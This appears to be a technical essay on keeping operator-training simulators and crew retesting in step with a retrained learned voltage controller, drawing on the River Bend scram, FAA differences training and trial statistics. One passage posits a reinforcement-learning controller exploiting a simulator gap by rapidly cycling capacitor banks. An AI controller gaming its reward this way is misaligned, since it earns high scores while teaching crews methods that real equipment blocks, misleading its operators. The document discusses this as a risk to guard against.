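River Bend is a nuclear plant in Louisiana operated by Entergy. At 8:37 a.m. on 25 December 2014, it was running at 85% power when part of its reactor protection system lost power. Staff had already put the other half of the system into its tripped state because of a fault found two days earlier, so the reactor shut down automatically (a "scram").

The crew then had to control the water level in the reactor vessel. According to NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 29, 2014* (2014), the water rose to 56 inches on the level scale, and the high level tripped the running feedwater pump. Once the level had dropped below 51 inches, the crew tried to start a second pump, but it failed, so they started a third. The startup valve, which regulates feedwater at low flow, would not open in automatic or manual mode. The level fell to 8.1 inches before the operators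 lined up another valve by hand and restored the level to normal.

The NRC sent a special inspection team, which reported on 7 July 2015. *River Bend Talking Points to Region IV Allegations* (2015), a post on a blog critical of the plant, quotes passages from the team's report.

According to these passages, the high water level came only four minutes after the scram, too soon for the operators to gain control, and they told the inspectors that the plant had not behaved as it did in simulator training. Entergy estimated that 500,000 pounds of water an hour had leaked past the closed feedwater valves, about 3% of the full-power flow and more than three times the design limit. At that rate, about 15 tonnes would leak through in four minutes.

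Tests had already revealed excessive leakage through the feedwater valves in 1986, and according to a March 2013 work order, the leak complicated control of the water level after a scram. The operators had a procedure for closing other valves to stop it. But according to Entergy's reply to the NRC, reproduced on the same blog in *look what my complaint did discovered* (2015), the simulator's feedwater valves did not leak at all. The simulator's startup valve also opened without the delay of up to eight minutes that occurred in the plant. That error is similar to the voltage controller's, since an operator who expects a valve to open at once will soon conclude that a delayed one has failed.

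On 10 September 2015 the NRC issued its *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2015), which cited three errors in the simulator: the leakage, the behaviour of the startup valve's controller, and the alarms that follow a loss of power to the protection system. The agency concluded that these errors had led to negative training and had complicated the crew's response. White is the second-lowest of four levels and means low to moderate safety significance. In its press release, NRC (2015) said that operators took some actions that "unnecessarily complicated the plant's response". Entergy agreed with the finding.

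River Bend is good evidence that licensed professionals carry a simulator's errors into the control room, and that staff can know about a difference for years without anyone correcting the simulator. The simulator was only part of the trouble, because a pump and several circuit breakers also failed, and the crew kept the plant safe. The mismatch also came from a decades-old leak, not from an update to the plant.

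Entergy traced the problem to gaps in how the plant identified and communicated such differences. Its simulator checklist left out the list of operator workarounds, the improvised methods crews use to cope with faulty equipment. Entergy then corrected the simulator, trained the crews on the changes and interviewed licensed operators about other differences. It also told crews to save plant data and alarm records after a transient, so that instructors could compare them with the simulator. A utility with a learned controller could adopt most of these measures.

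### Refreshing the simulator for a new version

Engineers can copy a learned controller exactly, unlike a leaking valve, so they should install the released software in the simulator, with the same parameters, rather than a model that imitates it. Comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files' contents, will confirm that the simulator and the control room have identical files. The supporting software has to match too, because a different version of a mathematical library can slightly change a calculation and, near a threshold, change when the controller acts.

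Identical software can behave differently if its inputs differ. Suppose the voltage controller starts its delay only after five low readings in a row. In the control room, a reading arrives every 4 seconds, so the fifth comes 16 to 20 seconds after a sag begins. If the simulator supplies a reading every second, the fifth comes after 4 to 5 seconds. The simulated controller would act 13.5 seconds too early on average, even with every parameter correct. Engineers therefore have to copy the whole path from the measurement to the controller, including delays, averaging, missing data and the scaling of each input.

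If the controller learns online, the simulator also needs a snapshot of its parameters and any other stored data that affects its behavior. Instructors should restore the same snapshot before every scenario. Otherwise the controller will learn from the first crew's exercise, and the second crew will face a slightly different controller. Switching learning off during exercises avoids this, but the simulated controller won't adapt during a long disturbance as the real one would. In either case, the result applies to the controller as it was when the engineers took the snapshot.

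The last step is a regression test, which checks that the refreshed simulator still reproduces events recorded on the grid. Engineers can do this in two parts:

- They feed the recorded measurements to the copied controller and check that it issues the same commands at the same times as the real one did.
- They then let the simulated grid respond to those commands and compare its voltages with the recorded ones.

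If the first part fails, the fault lies in the software or its inputs. If only the second fails, the fault is probably in the model of the grid. A new version has no operating record before its release, but engineers can instead use the commands it produced while running in parallel with the old version.

Recorded events will rarely include a stall, so the instructors have to stage one. If they only block the controller's commands, its display may keep showing normal messages, whereas a real stall might freeze the display or set off an alarm. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness, because they reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the warnings that came with the sensor failure.

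All of this has to fit into a month. Engineers can automate the copying, the checksums and most of the replay, so a routine refresh might take a day or two once the system is set up. An unexplained mismatch could take much longer to investigate. It is safest to hold the release until the simulator is ready, which also lets the crews practise with the new version first.

### When the controller learned in the same simulator

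Developers often train reinforcement-learning controllers in simulation because a controller that learned by trial and error on a live grid could cause blackouts. If the utility then tests its crews in the same simulator, any errors in the simulated grid will affect both the controller and the test.

Suppose the simulator assumes a short-circuit capacity of 2,000 MVA at some point on the network, but the true figure is 4,000 MVA. A 20 Mvar capacitor bank raises the voltage there by 1% in the simulator but by only 0.5% on the real grid. During training, the controller learns that one bank corrects a 1% sag. In the crew test, it connects one bank, the voltage recovers, and the crew learn to expect this. On the real grid, the voltage recovers only halfway, and the crew may think the controller has stalled. Repeating the crew test a hundred times in the same simulator would not reveal the problem,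 because every run would contain the same error.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse, since a controller may learn to exploit a simulator error that earns it rewards. Capacitor banks normally have to discharge for several minutes before anyone can reconnect them. If the simulator omits this delay, a controller might learn to correct the voltage by switching one bank on and off repeatedly. It would score well in the simulator, and crews would get used to a method that the real equipment would block.

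River Bend's simulator could have misled a controller the same way it misled the operators. A controller trained on it would have learned to manage the water level with valves that closed tightly. It might then have let the level rise too far, leaving the correction to a crew who also wrongly expected the valves to close tightly.

Recorded events are the best protection, as long as the developers did not also use them for training. In the example, a few records of a bank switching in would show that the voltage rises by 0.5%, not 1%. Engineers can also vary uncertain quantities, for example by training the controller and testing the crews with capacities from 1,500 to 5,000 MVA. A second simulator for the crew tests helps if another team built it from different data, because two simulators that take their line data from the same company database will share its errors.

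Even if shared errors make the simulated voltage somewhat wrong, a crew test could still show whether operators notice an alarm or find the right switch. Evidence about how long crews have to act, or whether they recognise a failure, depends much more on the simulator's accuracy.

### Simulators on grids and pipelines

Large grid control centres generally have a dispatcher training simulator, which combines a model of the company's network with copies of the control-room displays. Other centres train dispatchers on a generic simulator of an invented network, which can teach the principles of restoring power after a blackout but not how a particular controller behaves. Pipeline simulators calculate flow and pressure and show them on screens like those in the control room.

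The rules for these simulators are much less demanding than the NRC's rules for nuclear ones. NERC's PER-005-2 requires companies responsible for certain critical operating limits to train for emergencies with simulation that replicates the grid's behaviour, but it doesn't require performance testing throughout the simulator's life, as the NRC does. PHMSA lets pipeline companies use a tabletop exercise instead of a simulator. None of these rules sets a deadline for adding a new controller version to the simulator.

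No grid or pipeline company appears to have published an account of a training simulator that runs the live version of a learned controller. Some may have such a simulator, since companies disclose little about their control rooms, but few learned controllers are in service. A utility that buys a learned controller could ask the vendor for a second copy for the simulator, with each update delivered before its release date. Without that term in the contract, the utility's engineers might have to build an imitation from the controller's observed behavior and start again each time the vendor changed it.

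## How much retesting would crews need?

Once the simulator runs the current controller, the utility has to decide how often to test its crews on it. Testing all six crews of the invented control room for one day after each of 12 monthly updates would take 72 crew-days a year. If only two updates a year triggered a new test, the total would be 12 crew-days. A utility could probably schedule 12, but even 72 would give only weak evidence about rare failures, because six crews are a small sample.

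### Briefing, training and testing

A briefing tells a crew what has changed, for example that the controller now acts after 10 seconds instead of 60. In crew training, operators practise with the new version until they respond well. A crew test shows whether the crew and the controller together still perform well enough. These activities can't replace one another, because an operator may remember the briefing but still wait a minute in a real stall, and a well-trained crew may be too slow for the grid even when it responds as fast as anyone could.

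US reactor operators must requalify under 10 CFR 55.59. Each operator must complete a programme of no more than 24 months and pass a written examination and an annual operating test. The plant must make sure operators are "cognizant of facility design changes" and have them practise a list of events. The event most like a stalled voltage controller is a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the reactor's power. Operators practise it on a two-year cycle, which is far too slow for a controller that is retrained monthly. The NRC may also approve a programme that a plant bases on its own analysis of what operators need to learn.

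The rules for newer reactor designs, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, allow longer gaps between requalification examinations, up to 24 months. An operator who fails must stop licensed duties until they complete remedial training and pass a retake.

Requalification therefore briefs, trains and tests the operators, but like NERC's verification of grid operators, it doesn't validate the design. Suppose all 24 operators in the utility's six four-person crews face a stall of the 10-second version. Fourteen take over in time, and the other ten succeed after extra practice. The training records will list 24 qualified operators, but only 58% of them coped with the new version at the first attempt, which would count against the design in an integrated system validation. A utility that wants to use requalification results as evidence about its controller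 should at least record first attempts separately.

### How aviation matches training to a change

Pilots often fly several variants of the same aircraft, and the FAA has a system for deciding how much training each variant needs. Its specialists on the Flight Standardization Board compare a new variant with a base aircraft that pilots already know. The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), describes five levels of "differences training", each with a corresponding level of checking. The last column of the table applies these levels to the invented voltage controller.

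| Level | Training | Check after training | Possible controller update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots read a bulletin or manual page | None at the time | Delay changes from 60 to 58 seconds |
| B | Lecture, video or computer course | Check on one task or system | Controller displays its reasons in a new form |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | Check on such a device | Banks connect in a new order |
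| D | Practice of whole tasks in real time on a more capable device | Partial proficiency check | Delay changes from 60 to 10 seconds |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft | Usually a full proficiency check | Vendor replaces the model and adds new kinds of action |

The board can assign different levels for training and checking, so a variant might need practice on a device but only a simple check afterwards.

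The FAA limits Level A to differences that pilots will find obvious and easy to accommodate, or that won't harm safety if a pilot forgets them. The same limit would suit control rooms well. The 10-second delay is neither obvious nor safe to forget, so an email to the crews would not be enough, even if everyone read it.

The board tests pilots as well as using the manufacturer's description of the differences. In some tests, pilots current on the base aircraft fly a check in it and then fly the variant without training on it. If they struggle, the variant needs a higher level of training. In another, pilots take the proposed training first, and the board then observes them in a proficiency check and realistic flights. If the training proves deficient, the manufacturer can revise it and repeat the test with different pilots. The board can skip flight tests when analysis shows that a change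 doesn't affect handling or significantly affect systems and procedures.

A utility could borrow this approach by testing six crews on the 10-second version, three without warning and three after a briefing. If the briefed crews did much better, the briefing would probably be worthwhile. If both groups were late, the crews would need practice or the controller would need a different delay.

The 737 MAX exposed the weaknesses of this system. The FAA assigned Level B training to pilots moving from the previous 737, so they could qualify with a computer course that didn't mention MCAS. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to seek a low level because it saves airlines money. The board's decision also depends on what it knows about the aircraft. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), the international review found that Boeing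 had not adequately briefed regulators about the flight control system.

FlightGlobal reported that the reviewers also urged the FAA to reconsider how it certifies variants. The 2025 guidance now recommends choosing a base aircraft that shows both the most significant differences and the total changes over the design's life. For large passenger aircraft, the pilots in these tests must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* traces this requirement to a 2021 law passed after the accidents.

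When Boeing redesigned MCAS, the FAA had an advisory board review separately whether airline pilots could reasonably manage the new design's failures and whether the proposed training was appropriate (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). A utility should ask both questions about an update, since more training is a poor remedy for a controller that leaves crews too little time to act.

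### How little a few successes prove

If crews fail to take over in time with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
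| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Eight successes in eight trials are compatible with crews failing almost a third of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a single failure, or 93 with one failure.

Such a strict test would also reject many good updates. If the true failure rate were 2%, there would be a 70% chance of at least one failure in 59 trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but scenarios run by the same crew are not. A crew that believes the controller waits 60 seconds will probably respond late to every stall, so ten runs mostly measure the same misunderstanding. The crew will also learn from the first staged stall to expect another, so only the first can show how it responds to a surprise.

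Statisticians can estimate roughly how many independent trials a set of related runs is worth. For *k* crews with *m* runs each, it is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs by the same crew. With six crews, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 runs are worth about 16 independent trials. If all 60 succeed, the upper bound is about 17% instead of 5%. More runs help very little, because *n*<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed *k*/*ρ*, which is 20 here. Even a thousand successful runs by six crews could not bring the bound below 14%.

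A small utility has an advantage if it tests all six of its crews and wants to know only about them, because it doesn't have to allow for differences between these crews and others it might have tested. But its operators will eventually leave, and extra runs still won't surprise the crews as the first stall did.

The NRC sets no minimum number of trials in its review guide. It asks applicants to document the statistical and logical basis for concluding that performance will be acceptable, and to allow a margin because real performance may vary somewhat more than test performance. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from engineering arguments. For the voltage controller, these might include an operating envelope and a replay showing that nothing else has changed.

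### Getting more from each run

Evaluators lose information when they record only a pass or a fail. If the limit is 90 seconds, a crew that takes over after 60 seconds and one that takes over after 89 both pass, but the slower crew has almost no margin. Evaluators who also record the times could notice a problem before any crew fails.

The utility can learn even more by having the same crews use both versions. Suppose some crews are faster than others, and takeover times have a standard deviation of 12 seconds across crews. If six crews use the old version and six others use the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average time is about ±15 seconds, so the utility could easily miss a 10-second slowdown. If the same six crews use both versions, the interval depends only on how much the change in time varies from crew to crew. If that change has a standard deviation of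 4 seconds, the interval narrows to about ±4 seconds, with half as many crews.

A paired comparison has to use different scenarios of similar difficulty, because crews would remember a repeated one. It also measures only the change between versions, so if crews were already too slow with the old version, the new one could show no change and still be unacceptable.

Results from earlier versions can add evidence if the versions behave alike in the task concerned. Suppose crews have blocked the controller in time in all 40 earlier runs and all 12 runs with the latest version. If we treat the runs as independent for simplicity, the latest 12 give an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate. If a replay shows little difference between the versions, the utility might count each earlier run as half a run, which brings the total to 32 and lowers the bound to about 9%. The weight of one half is a judgment,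 so the utility should choose it before seeing the new results. It should give no weight to old runs of a task that an update has clearly changed, such as taking over from a stall after the delay falls from 60 seconds to 10.

### The yearly burden for six crews

The table compares four policies, assuming that each test takes a crew one day.

| Policy | Crew-days a year | Average days per crew |
|---|---|---|
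| Test all six crews after each of 12 updates | 72 | 12 |
| Test two crews, in rotation, after each of 12 updates | 24 | 4 |
| Test all six crews after two triggered updates | 12 | 2 |
| Test two crews, in rotation, after two triggered updates | 4 | 0.7 |

If the crews share 12-hour shifts equally, each works about 122 shifts a year. Twelve test days would equal about 10% of those shifts, and two days less than 2%. For crews of four, 72 crew-days are 288 person-days, not counting instructors and evaluators. Testing six crews in turn on one simulator takes at least six days, so each monthly release would be delayed by about a week even if nothing went wrong.

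Testing all six crews after two triggered updates seems the best starting point. Giving every crew a half-hour briefing on each of the other ten updates would add 30 crew-hours a year. Testing only two crews takes less time, but even if both succeeded the first time, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of 78%, and the other four crews would get no practice.

### Running out of fresh crews

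Repeated testing soon conflicts with the NRC's advice to avoid participants who took part in earlier evaluations. The NRC also expects a small pilot study before the main test, with different participants. If a control room with six crews uses one in the pilot study and three in the main test, it has two fresh crews left, too few for a second test of the same size. If a tenth of its 24 operators left each year, the utility would need about 20 months to hire enough new people for one fresh crew of four.

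The rule protects against crews who know the scenarios or what the testers hope to find. But to test a retrained controller, the utility needs participants with long experience of the old version, because those are the people the update may mislead. It could reasonably reuse its crews if it wrote new scenarios, mixed stalls with events in which the controller worked normally, and didn't tell crews which version they had. Rotating crews would also help, because a crew that takes part in every third test has more time to forget the last one, though it will still expect trouble in the simulator.

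Utilities that use the same vendor's controller could lend each other crews. About ten control rooms with six crews each could supply the 59 independent trials. But visiting operators would not know the local network, displays or procedures, and the NRC wants participants whose performance has levelled off before a test begins. Training the visitors could take far longer than the test.

A regional test centre might be a more sensible way to divide the work. It could test crews from many utilities on a simplified network to find out how people respond to a shorter delay or an unfamiliar order of switching. Each utility would then run a small test on its own simulator. The centre could also keep scenarios secret and employ evaluators who have no stake in the release. Nuclear regulation offers a partial precedent, because the US Code of Federal Regulations allows outside organisations to run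 requalification programmes with NRC approval. However, the centre's results might not fully apply to every utility, because a voltage controller trained on one utility's data may behave differently from its neighbour's, whereas an aircraft type behaves the same way for every airline.

### Keeping the skill to take over

A crew may take over late because it expects the controller to behave like the old version, or because its operators have forgotten how to control the voltage by hand. To separate these causes, evaluators can add a scenario in which they announce at the start that the controller is off. If the crew does well there but badly when the controller stalls without warning, its expectations or attention are more likely causes than its manual skill.

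Better controllers could make manual skill harder to keep. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their example, a better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But when the checker fails, staff who had the better one initially detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the weaker one. These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs and rates of skill loss, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't predict what grid crews would do.

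Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. A change in patients or effort could explain part of the decline. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Other simulator research found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the mental skills that manual flying requires. This is worrying for control rooms, where working out what has happened is usually harder than operating the switch.

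Nuclear regulation already requires a minimum amount of practice. To stay active, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A similar rule for grid operators would be easy to administer but might achieve little, because an operator can spend a whole shift watching a good controller without switching anything by hand. A rule that counts manual exercises, such as an hour each month in a simulator with the controller off, would be better.

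Training that starts after a problem appears may come too late. If skill declines by 10% a month and new training takes four months to take effect, Gan and Gan's calculation implies that crews need to start with about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the skill they will need. A crew that started with exactly enough skill would have about 73% of it left by the last month before the training helped.

Gan and Gan propose tests with planted errors, scored for both misses and false alarms. With 100 faulty and 100 normal cases, such a test can distinguish people who detect half the errors from people who detect 90%, but it can't reliably detect how much skill someone loses in one period. Crews could never run 200 takeovers, but an operator might judge 200 one-minute recordings of the controller in an afternoon. This would measure whether operators recognise a stall, though not whether the crew can then correct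 the voltage together.

### Would crews ignore the notices?

Frequent updates could tire crews or lead them to ignore notices. If a utility sends 12 notices a year and only two affect the operators' work, deleting a notice unread will do no harm ten times out of 12. The NRC's warning that plants may neglect training on small modifications is related, but it concerns what plants provide, not whether operators pay attention. There seems to be little direct evidence from control rooms on how many notices are too many.

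The utility could brief crews only when a measured change might alter what they do, and begin each briefing with the practical consequence: "If nothing has switched after 10 seconds, take over." But crews would then assume that no briefing meant no change, even if the engineers had failed to measure the delay.

Releasing fewer versions avoids part of this problem. With quarterly updates, even testing all six crews every time would take 24 crew-days a year instead of 72, and each crew would have about 360 hours on shift with each version instead of 120. The controller would adapt more slowly to changes in the grid, so the utility would have to weigh that against the time saved. It would still have to give crews practice with any change that could cause harm if an operator forgot about it.
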